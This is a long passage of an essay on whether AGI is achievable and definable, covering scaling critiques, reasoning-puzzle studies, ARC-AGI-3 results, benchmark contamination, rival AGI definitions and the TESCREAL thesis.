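Van Rooij and colleagues have a sound point about the word "inevitable". Anyone who claims that a search is bound to succeed in practice should have a method that provably finishes in a realistic time, and no AI company has published such a proof. Guerzhoy agrees that there is no proof AGI is inevitable. But a company that says it will probably succeed, as Bengio also expects, needs evidence that its methods keep working as tasks get harder, rather than a proof. Complexity theory has so far provided no evidence either way.

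## Whether larger models are getting there: engineering doubts and test results

Without a proof on either side, the argument depends on what AI systems can do and how fast they improve. People who make the methods objection usually criticize scaling, which means training ever larger models of the same kind on more data with more computing power. The best-known of these critics are AI researchers and cognitive scientists, who disagree about what is missing.

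Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks language models still lack reliable generalisation. In a talk at the Royal Society in London in October 2025, reported by R&D World, he said that they often go wrong on anything unlike their training data, a problem he had written about in 1998. His examples included pictures with five hands when the user had asked for three, and wiring diagrams that might kill anyone who followed them. He also attacked the evidence for scaling, the "scaling laws" that companies rely on, which are curves fitted to past results. Marcus compares them to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, which held for decades and then stopped holding. He considers Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, both from 2025, signs that the gains from scaling are running out too. He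 would rather build systems from different kinds of parts, since he thinks the mind works that way.

In early 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that nobody would "get to human-level AI by just scaling up LLMs" (Fortune, 2025). He thinks an intelligent system needs a world model, an internal simulation that predicts the results of the system's actions. The system can then plan by trying out actions in the simulation and choosing the sequence that works best. In his view, an LLM just produces one token after another. He has also argued that an LLM's errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *p* of being right, and errors are independent and never corrected, the chance that an answer of *T* tokens contains no error is pᵀ, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer.

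In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes four fallacies to explain why forecasts of AGI keep failing. The first is to treat success at a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence, which Stuart Dreyfus had compared to a monkey climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon. The second is to assume that what people find easy is easy for machines, though computers mastered chess long before any robot could clear a table. The third is to use words such as "understand" for what programs do, which misleads the forecasters themselves. The fourth is to forget how much of intelligence may depend on the body.

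Mitchell and three colleagues, led by Claire Stevenson, later tested generalisation directly by giving letter puzzles to adults, children aged seven to nine and four AI models. For example, if "ab" changes to "ac", what should "gh" change to? The participants then had to apply the same kind of rule to the Greek alphabet and to an alphabet of arbitrary symbols. According to the University of Amsterdam, the children solved 67% of the puzzles with symbols, while the models sometimes fell below 20%. This is good evidence that Marcus's complaint applied to the models of 2025.

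### What the AAAI survey asked

For a report on the future of AI research, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked its community how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI. The Decoder reported that 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

About two thirds of the survey's 475 respondents worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research. Roughly a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI, and about 55% answered those on reasoning, so the 76% may be based on far fewer than 475 people.

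The wording of the question matters more than the sample. It asked about scaling up all current approaches, not just LLMs. It didn't ask whether AGI is possible or when it might arrive, so someone who expected a new idea to produce AGI within five years could have answered "very unlikely". Many respondents seem to have thought that current approaches lacked symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic. Of those who took the questions on reasoning, 62% thought these methods would have to make up at least half of a system that reasoned as well as people do. The same report's chapter on embodied AI found "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to machines with human-level performance.

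A majority this large is a reason to doubt anyone who calls scaling a sure route to AGI. But the majority was making a forecast in early 2025, and AI has changed a great deal since.

### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025 an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), appeared to give the sceptics experimental support. The researchers tested reasoning models, which are LLMs trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering. They used puzzles because the answers to published mathematics exams may be in the training data, and because they could make the puzzles gradually harder.

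In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg to hold disks temporarily and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary LLMs matched or beat the reasoning models while writing less. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to about zero. As the puzzles neared that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt made almost no difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches may face "fundamental barriers" to general reasoning.

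Lawsen (2025) found a mistake in the Apple team's tests and described it in a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. In another of the puzzles, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the Apple team tested such cases and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

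Lawsen also argued that the Tower of Hanoi test measured whether models would write out very long answers. One model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". A solution for ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, so by the formula pᵀ a model that gets 99.99% of tokens right will write only 37% of such solutions without an error. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, nearly all the programs were correct. He admits that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.

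The Apple team dropped the impossible crossings and the largest towers from a revised version of its paper, but had a good answer to the objection about length. With eight disks, the models typically made an illegal move around the 40th of 255 moves, long before they ran out of room for output. A small, constant chance of error on each move doesn't explain this well either, since one of the same models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly always completed all 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle.

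Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the point about length by asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still failed at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. In River Crossing, Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across with a boat that held four, but had trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. The number of moves was evidently a poor guide to that puzzle's difficulty, which seems to have depended instead on how few of the possible sequences led to a solution.

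The models of early 2025 were bad at carrying out a long procedure without running code. They may still have been able to reason, because a model that writes a correct program for 15 disks has found the procedure. Most people would also lose their place while reciting 1,023 moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that a teacher who sets an integral wants to see whether the student understands integration, and learns nothing if the student uses software. That is reasonable for an exam, but an employer would let the student use the software.

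Landgrebe and Smith cite the Apple paper as evidence that reasoning models can't cope with sequences absent from their training data. The Tower of Hanoi is an odd example, because it is a standard exercise in programming textbooks.

### Games without instructions

A fairer test of Marcus's claim would use tasks that no model has seen. The ARC Prize Foundation, which the AI researcher François Chollet co-founded, designed such a test and described it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of small computer games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player gets no instructions, so it has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. The designers avoided words, numbers and anything resembling an existing game.

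The foundation tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and does not mean that a typical person solves all of them.

Scores depend on efficiency as well as success. For each level the model completes, it gets

S = (h/a)²,

where *h* is the number of actions a fairly good human player needed and *a* is the number the model used. (A cap limits the credit for beating the human.) A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones, and in its official tests the foundation stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions.

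When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any model, 0.50%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. OpenAI's new model scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

Astra also scored 99.9% in a second run. The difference came from the harness, the ordinary code that connects a model to the game. The standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, while the other preserved its internal reasoning from one turn to the next and compressed the record when it grew too long. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Many reports, including The Next Web's own, had compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored in the standard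 harness. The fair comparison is between that 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% in the same harness, which is still a large improvement.

This partly supports the speaker at the World Science Festival who credited recent progress to the code around the model. But nothing in ARC Prize's description of the second harness is specific to these games. That distinguishes it from the hand-made harnesses the foundation tried earlier, one of which raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

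The result is awkward for LeCun as well. ARC Prize reports that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules, which ARC Prize calls "symbolic world models", and invented a shorthand to track them. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, presumably in the run with the higher score. In OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". LeCun could answer that a grid with a handful of fixed rules is much simpler than a kitchen. Marcus could point out that he has been recommending explicit rules, although here the model came up with them itself.

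Astra played games that the foundation keeps private, so it is unlikely to have memorised them. But developers can also prepare a model for a test by training it on huge numbers of imitations. The foundation believes this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used those tests' number-to-colour code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the tests. Developers had about five months to make imitations of ARC-AGI-3 before Astra came out. If OpenAI trained Astra on such imitations, the 62.7% overstates how well it would handle a new kind of game.

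### A failed prediction and a weakness that remains

LeCun made a bolder claim in an interview in January 2022. He thought that no text explained something as obvious as the fact that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that a language model would therefore never learn it, however powerful it became. By 2023 chatbots were answering the question correctly. They might have learned that example from his interview, which was on the web by then, but they could also answer correctly about other objects on other surfaces. Like Bender and Koller with their bear, LeCun mistakenly assumed that a model needs a sentence stating the fact, when it can infer the fact from thousands of stories in which people move trays, carts and tables with things on them.

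The sceptics' case has held up better on lasting learning. A new employee is more useful after six months because of what she has learned on the job. A language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, and whatever it works out during a task is lost unless software saves it. The AAAI panel listed the inability to learn continuously among the main shortcomings of current systems, along with poor long-term planning and the lack of a memory for past episodes. Das reports in *Forget AGI if AI models stay inconsistent with jagged skills* that in February 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still thought systems needed the ability to learn on their own, and put AGI five to eight years away. Astra's two scores show how much performance depends on what the software saves. Better storage may be enough for most jobs, but nobody has shown that yet.

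Companies also admit that their models' abilities are uneven, or "jagged". Asked in spring 2026 how close AGI was, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected it within a couple of years, R&D World reports. In the same interview, he called the technology superhuman at many tasks, such as writing code, but said it still struggled with some very basic ones. Bengio, who expects human-level AI, said a single "AGI moment" may never come, because a system can be dangerously capable in some ways while still stupid in others.

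### Whether the scores can be trusted

Critics reply to all such results that high scores are a poor guide to ability. Landgrebe and Smith make the most detailed case. They start with contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes questions or answers from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI systems. In one study, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess it, which is hard to do without having seen the question. A review of 55 studies concluded that no method of detecting contamination works reliably in all conditions, so outsiders can rarely rule it out.

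Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the code so that the project's own tests pass. The leading models had reached about 80% when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting scores on it. OpenAI had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

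These faults bias the score in opposite directions, since remembered solutions raise it and tests that reject correct code lower it. The audit therefore shows that the benchmark had stopped measuring skill accurately, but not that the models were worse programmers than their scores suggested.

Landgrebe and Smith contrast the 80% with the roughly 23% that they say leading models scored on SWE-bench Pro, which uses code that was not publicly available. They acknowledge that its tasks are longer and harder, which explains part of the gap. The 23% is also out of date, since it comes from the test's release in 2025. So neither number reliably shows how well current models program.

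These cases illustrate Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between two anonymous answers, is a clear example because some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best one.

Goodhart's law fits the history of ARC-AGI-3 rather well. Models that had made great progress on the foundation's earlier puzzles scored below 1% when the new games appeared, and scores rose once companies had a new target. But real improvement would produce the same rise. The two explanations differ about what happens next. If Astra's ability is general, it should do fairly well on the next unfamiliar test from the first day, and if its developers mainly prepared it for ARC-AGI-3, it should start near zero again. (Whether any test can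 measure generality depends on what the word means, which is a matter for the definition objection.)

### Problems nobody had solved

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of a collection of very difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath, and that it had earlier helped to solve long-standing open problems. The claim about open problems is more interesting, because contamination can't explain the answer to a question that no one has answered before. FrontierMath's problems have known answers, and OpenAI commissioned much of the collection and has had access to many of them.

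A problem listed as open may already have a published solution. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact, it had done a useful literature search, finding published solutions that the keeper of a well-known list of the problems had missed. A result counts against the critics only if it survives a check by specialists in the field. They also need to know how much of the work people did, because "helped to solve" could mean a great deal or very little.

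If even a few such results hold up, the claim that LLMs only retrieve or recombine what they have read becomes very hard to defend, unless "recombine" also covers what mathematicians do. Marcus's complaint that the systems are unreliable would still stand, because an unreliable system can sometimes succeed. Unreliability matters more for hospital prescriptions than for proofs, because a mathematician can throw away nine bad proofs and keep the good one.

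Mathematics also suits reasoning models unusually well. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, these models can automate a field if the underlying model knows enough about it and answers can be checked exactly. Mathematics and programming largely meet both conditions. But there is no exact way to check whether a manager handled a resignation well or a teacher chose the right moment to be strict, so a company can't train a model on millions of automatically marked attempts at either.

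## The argument that AGI has no usable definition

AGI has dozens of definitions, so critics who say that nobody has defined it overstate the problem. The serious complaint is that even existing systems count as AGI under some definitions and not others, and people who use the term rarely say which definition they mean. A company that could not automate a teacher's judgement might still claim to have built AGI if its definition left that judgement out.

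### One model, four definitions

OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, but GPT-5 is a good test case because one of the definitions below comes with a detailed score for it.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do most economically valuable work better than people. GPT-5 almost certainly doesn't qualify, since people had to set its tasks and check its results. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues point out in *Position* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper, that the charter doesn't make clear whether physical work counts. If it does, an AGI must be able to bathe a patient and mend a roof, but OpenAI closed its robotics research division in 2021, which suggests that it did not mean to include physical work. The wording also implies that people must put a system to use before it qualifies, so a law against software accountants could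 stop an excellent one from counting.

Morris and colleagues, who include Legg, propose levels instead. A system reaches a level by performing that well on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills:

- *Emerging*: equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better.
- *Competent*: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults.
- *Expert*: at least the 90th percentile.
- *Virtuoso*: at least the 99th percentile.
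- *Superhuman*: better than everyone.

In September 2023, DeepMind researchers rated ChatGPT an "Emerging AGI", although it was already competent at short essays and simple code. They thought "Competent AGI" matched most earlier uses of the term, and placed the definition in OpenAI's charter higher, at "Virtuoso". GPT-5 must be at least Emerging. Whether it is Competent depends on a standard list of tasks, which the paper left for others to draw up. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose several levels of generality as well. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they object that DeepMind's scheme makes every system either "narrow" or "general". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google researchers wrote that a "lack of empirical grounding" still makes it hard to communicate progress.

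Psychologists have long had a definition of general intelligence, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) notes with surprise that the debate about AI has mostly gone on without it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, is an exception. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and his 32 co-authors include Marcus and Bengio. They count a system as AGI if its thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. Their list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of a system's score, and only a system that scores 100% is AGI.

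GPT-5 scored 57%, up from 27% for GPT-4. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, 7 out of 10 for reasoning about unfamiliar problems, and zero for storing new long-term memories. Such an uneven profile would be very strange in a person. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so a short set of tests can show a lot about them, but GPT-5's marks in mathematics are no guide to its memory.

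Equal weights also mean that a system unable to store any new memory could score 90%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that mental abilities depend on one another, and that an extreme deficiency in one usually impairs a person seriously. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten marks together and takes the tenth root, would reflect this and give GPT-5 a score of zero. A system needs full marks in every ability to reach 100% with either average, but the choice of average changes how close it appears to be.

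In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their three tiers of evidence: the lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the middle includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They argue that leading language models meet the lower two, and that few people meet the highest. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems exist. They were writing about the leading models of early 2026, which either included GPT-5 or had only just surpassed it.

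Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replies that success on benchmarks does not entail general intelligence, and that Chen and colleagues mistake improving approximations of intelligence for intelligence itself. The definition he signed with Hendrycks also relies on tests, but they include tests of memory, which GPT-5 failed. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) objects instead that the commentary shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The shift matters because a system might fit the older, looser description and still be nowhere near doing most of the world's paid work.

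So GPT-5 is not AGI by the charter, is at least "emerging" AGI by DeepMind's levels, scores 57% on Hendrycks's tests and probably passes Chen's standard. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) similarly used different definitions to assess the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. DeepMind's levels, Hendrycks's tests and Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills did not, and economic definitions could not settle it without evidence that the systems were replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so others might score some of these differently, but the general result is easy to believe. The rival measures are "three quantities" rather than estimates of one.

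This makes "AGI" ambiguous rather than meaningless. Everyone in this debate could agree on what GPT-5 can do, and most of the definitions are clear enough to apply to it. The ambiguity does harm when people switch between definitions. A company might attract investors with the charter's definition and later announce that it has built AGI in Chen's sense. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft reportedly used yet another test, based on profits.

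### Why no test covers everything

Raji, Bender, Hanna and colleagues (2021) think that benchmarks of "general" ability are falsely claimed to cover everything. The title of their paper, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. He finds a room for carrots and a hall of very light things, then opens a door labelled "Everything Else" and is back outside. The paper discusses tests of vision and language and sets AGI aside, but if no test can cover all of language, no test can cover all of thought either.

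Their evidence is how researchers built the tests. For GLUE, a well-known set of language tasks, the creators asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and dropped some because of licences, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. They did not use a theory of language to choose the tasks. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was meant to cover the whole world of objects, but about 45% of its images came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Searches in Hindi would have returned quite different pictures of a wedding or of spices. In 2021 Microsoft still called a model outscoring people on GLUE's successor "an important milestone toward general AI".

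Average scores are another problem, because the accuracy a system needs depends on the task. Raji and colleagues cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff's observation that 80% accuracy may be enough for identifying irises but not for identifying mushrooms to eat. They don't think a bigger benchmark would help, because it would still be incomplete.

They are right about these benchmarks, but a finite test can support a general conclusion if its tasks are drawn at random from a known population. A pollster who questions 1,000 people chosen this way can estimate the views of millions to within about three percentage points. Testers could compile a list of the tasks that accountants did last year and sample from that, but nobody has a list of every task.

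Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, offers a formal version of this point. Instead of calling a system AGI outright, he writes AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where A is the system, T is a set of tasks, μ gives the probability of meeting each task, Π measures performance and B is a budget of time, memory and other resources. One of his conditions is breadth:

Pr[Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ] ≥ 1 − δ, for a task τ drawn from μ.

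The system must reach the standard θ on all but a fraction δ of the tasks it meets. Further conditions cover learning, transfer between tasks and robustness, among other things. Majumdar then proves that the same system can be AGI under one μ and not under another.

Suppose a system does 95 of 100 tasks well and fails at the other five, and that δ is 10%. If all the tasks are equally common, it fails 5% of the time and satisfies the breadth condition. If those five tasks make up 20% of the work, it fails 20% of the time and does not satisfy the condition.

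The proof of the theorem is even simpler than this. It puts all the probability on either a task the system does well or one it does badly. It assumes only that performance varies from task to task, that the definition depends on μ, and that μ can be chosen freely, even to contain a single task. Nobody would call a system general because it did one task well, so the result mostly follows from what Majumdar put into the definition. Even so, the definition is sensible, and anyone who rejects it needs to explain how to weigh one task against another.

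Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in μ can destroy generality, but his proof needs a change larger than δ, the failure rate the definition tolerates. The system in the example would remain general under any shift of less than five percentage points. He also argues that no program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. The theorem he relies on concerns programs that may run forever, and it doesn't obviously apply to systems that must stay within a fixed budget. Even if it does apply, testers can gather good evidence about a particular system, as they do with other software.

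Majumdar concludes that claims of AGI are "not false but undefined" unless they specify the tasks and resources. But companies could meet this objection by giving a fuller definition. As he accepts, people are also general only relative to the tasks they usually face, and hardly anyone concludes from this that human intelligence is undefined.

### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, want researchers to drop AGI as the field's guiding aim. Margaret Mitchell, who worked on the stochastic parrots paper, is one of the 16 authors. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

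1. *Illusion of consensus.* A shared word hides disagreement about goals. They quote Christopher Summerfield, who writes that researchers hope to build AGI although "nobody really knows exactly what an AGI would look like".
2. *Supercharging bad science.* Vague concepts allow claims that no experiment could refute. One research team called a model's ability to link objects with their visual surroundings evidence of "imagination", without checking whether it resembled the human faculty.
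3. *Presuming value-neutrality.* People present a choice about what matters as a technical one. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite proposals for a "universal" measure of intelligence. Hendrycks's tests, which give speed the same weight as reasoning, also involve a judgement about which abilities are worth having.
4. *Goal lottery.* Luck or money selects the goal. Deep learning revived in the 2010s partly because chips suited to it happened to be available, after decades in which most researchers had neglected it and companies had poured money into hand-written expert systems.
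5. *Generality debt.* Developers use a tool's supposed flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. "General" can mean that a system performs many tasks, that it can learn any task, or that it copes with unfamiliar data, and most papers don't specify which.
6. *Normalised exclusion.* The people a technology affects have no say in its goals. Journalists often repeat claims that AI can replace experts in some field without asking any experts in that field.

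Only some of these traps are about definition. A precisely defined goal could still be adopted through luck rather than merit, or exclude nearly everyone from setting it, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues criticise the race for top benchmark scores on those grounds. Their examples show that the problems exist, but give much less evidence that AGI makes them worse, and several predate the current enthusiasm for AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also concede that they "cannot rule out" ways of keeping AGI as a goal while avoiding the traps.

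They recommend many specific goals in place of one, which is good advice for a field with many uses. They suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings" for researchers who insist on a single aim. But people disagree about what benefits human beings at least as much as they disagree about AGI, so the objection that AGI is too vague to be a goal applies to this aim too.

### Testing a system with no stated purpose

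Gebru and Torres make a more practical argument in their TESCREAL paper. Engineers test a product against a specification, which states what it should do and under what conditions. A bridge has a maximum load, and software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays is meant for a particular type of scanner and patient. Testers can try each product within those limits and beyond them. But as Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report, Gebru and Torres see no way to do this for a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment", because such a system has no normal conditions. Without a specification, nobody can test whether it is safe. They conclude that developers should build systems that are each for a stated task and setting.

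A defender of general systems can answer that testers can specify some things a system must not do without knowing everything it should do. "It must not help a beginner make nerve gas" is definite enough to test. Specialists can try to extract the instructions, and the developer can strengthen the safeguards and let them try again. Raji and colleagues themselves recommend studying abilities too broad for a benchmark to measure through audits and adversarial testing, in which people look for inputs that cause failures.

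The developer can then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Nuclear and railway regulators have long used safety cases. For an AI model, the developer might argue that it lacks some dangerous ability, or that it has the ability but the safeguards reliably block it.

This reply works for dangers that people have thought of. It is weaker for those they haven't, and a system that can attempt anything can go wrong in a great many ways. Even if testers fail to extract the nerve gas recipe, someone else might succeed. Gebru and Torres are right that no company can honestly call a general system safe for every purpose.

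But it doesn't follow that only scoped systems are worth building. Nobody can specify everything a laptop might do, yet engineers can test a laptop running one program for one purpose. A hospital could likewise test a general model on discharge letters and allow staff to use it only for those. The difficulty remains for chatbots that anyone can ask about anything, which is how most people use these models.

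### Vague words that still work

Goertzel defends AGI by arguing that generality comes in degrees. This is similar to arguing that a field can make progress without a settled definition of its subject. Biologists have made vaccines without agreeing on whether viruses are alive, and doctors do good work without agreeing on a definition of health.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept part of this. They note that people also dispute the meaning of "privacy", and they agree with scholars who consider the dispute useful because it lets the idea adapt to new technology. They object to people treating AGI as if everyone already agreed on what it means. Health also differs from AGI as a goal, because medical researchers mostly pursue specific aims, such as lower blood pressure or longer survival after a heart attack, and don't set a date for achieving health itself.

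A vague word causes trouble once something important depends on exactly where it applies. "Death" was clear enough for most purposes until ventilators could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working, and surgeons wanted organs for transplants. Doctors and lawyers then wrote a precise criterion. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called replacing a rough concept with an exact one "explication", and Aguilera Briones recommends it for AGI, with an added check on who writes the definition and who profits from it. Researchers can try to make systems more general without an exact threshold, but a government needs one if it wants rules to apply from the moment AGI arrives.

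Aguilera Briones doubts that more evidence about what AI can do will end the disagreement, because "intelligence" is partly a term of praise. That seems right, but a legislature can write a threshold into law without settling what intelligence is.

### Undefined or impossible

A critic who thinks that "AGI" means nothing can't consistently claim that AGI is impossible, or even that it hasn't arrived. When Chen and colleagues claim that it has arrived, such a critic can call the claim meaningless but not false, whereas Marcus can call it false because he has a definition of AGI.

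Majumdar suggests a way to combine the two complaints. If AGI means a system that can solve any problem, it would be either impossible or trivial. If "any" has no restriction, no computer qualifies, because some problems, such as the halting problem, are beyond every program. If someone restricts the problems to a set that a system could solve, the word "general" adds nothing to that restriction.

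The dilemma leaves out the definitions that matter, which fall between its two extremes. The definition in OpenAI's charter doesn't require a system to solve the halting problem, and a system that did most of the world's paid work would hardly be trivial. No one has shown that a score of 100% on Hendrycks's tests is unattainable. A restricted definition can also be informative, just as a driving licence that covers only certain vehicles still shows that the holder can drive them.

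Critics can be consistent if they define AGI before they argue that nobody can build it, as van Rooij and colleagues did. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite them among the critics of the concept of AGI, but the theorem van Rooij and colleagues prove depends on an exact definition, in which a system must do better than chance at behaving like a person. A proof about one definition doesn't apply to the others, so a company can always reply that it is building something else, but it should then have to say what that is.

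## The TESCREAL thesis: seven ideologies and a eugenic inheritance

A vague goal that nobody can test ought to have trouble attracting money, and AGI has attracted a great deal. Gebru and Torres explain this by the beliefs of the people who set the goal and paid for the work. According to Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a transcript of the two in conversation, they were writing about a "constellation of ideologies" in AI when they came up with a name for it. They combined the initials of seven ideologies into TESCREAL (pronounced "tess-cree-all"), and the journal *First Monday* published their paper, "The TESCREAL bundle", in April 2024. The argument contains five claims:

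1. The seven ideologies overlap so much in people and ideas that they form a single bundle.
2. They share a vision of a technological utopia, which AGI is supposed to bring about.
3. Their followers founded the AGI companies or supplied the early money.
4. The ideologies descend from the Anglo-American eugenics of the 20th century.
5. The eugenicists' prejudices survive in the movement to build AGI, and the resulting systems harm marginalised groups.

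The third claim has the best evidence and the fifth has the worst, although the fifth matters most to Gebru and Torres.

### The seven ideologies

Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a detailed digest of the paper, gives the founders and main beliefs of each:

- *Transhumanism* is the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.
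- *Extropianism* is a libertarian kind of transhumanism that expects technology and free markets to expand intelligence, order and lifespan without limit. Max More and Tom Morrow founded the Extropy Institute in 1988.
- *Singularitarianism* is the belief that self-improving AI will soon cause a rupture in human history, called the Singularity. An Extropian named Mark Plus coined the word in 1991, and its best-known advocates have been Kurzweil, who predicts the Singularity for 2045, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who once predicted it for 2025.
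- *Cosmism*, in the modern form that Goertzel set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), is the hope that sentient AIs and human minds copied into computers will spread through the universe and re-engineer it.
- *Rationalism* here means a community that tries to reason better by studying probability and common biases. It formed around LessWrong, a blog Yudkowsky founded in 2009.
- *Effective altruism* is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good with limited resources. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord organised it in Oxford in 2011, at first to fight global poverty.
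- *Longtermism* is the view that the far future should count for a great deal in ethics, since most people who will ever live may live then. Bostrom laid the groundwork, and MacAskill, Ord and Hilary Greaves developed it.

Some of these are beliefs, and others are communities whose members hold different beliefs. Much of the dispute about the acronym comes from treating the communities as beliefs.

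### One movement or several

Several leading figures were involved in more than one of these movements. Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active Extropians in the 1990s. Bostrom later co-founded the transhumanist association and influenced effective altruism and longtermism. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2000 and also started the main rationalist blog. Goertzel, who popularised the term AGI, took part in Extropian circles before he wrote his cosmist manifesto. The investor Peter Thiel and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gave money to several of the groups.

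Torres's later encyclopedia article, *TESCREAL*, describes the vision these people supposedly share. In this vision, advanced technology will create a new species of "posthumans", who will colonise the accessible universe. A superintelligent AGI could do the "paradise-engineering", and utopia probably won't happen without it. Its adherents therefore think humanity must build AGI as quickly as possible, while making sure its builders can control it.

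James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticized the paper in June 2023, when it was still a draft, in their essay *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and once ran the World Transhumanist Association. Both are left-wing futurists who object to grouping philosophies with incompatible tenets under one acronym and to blaming a cabal of rich men for promoting them. Extropians wanted markets to steer the future, whereas Hughes wants democratic governments to make new technologies safe and available to everyone. The two returned to the subject in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025), which is about what an alternative to "bourgeois futurism" would be.

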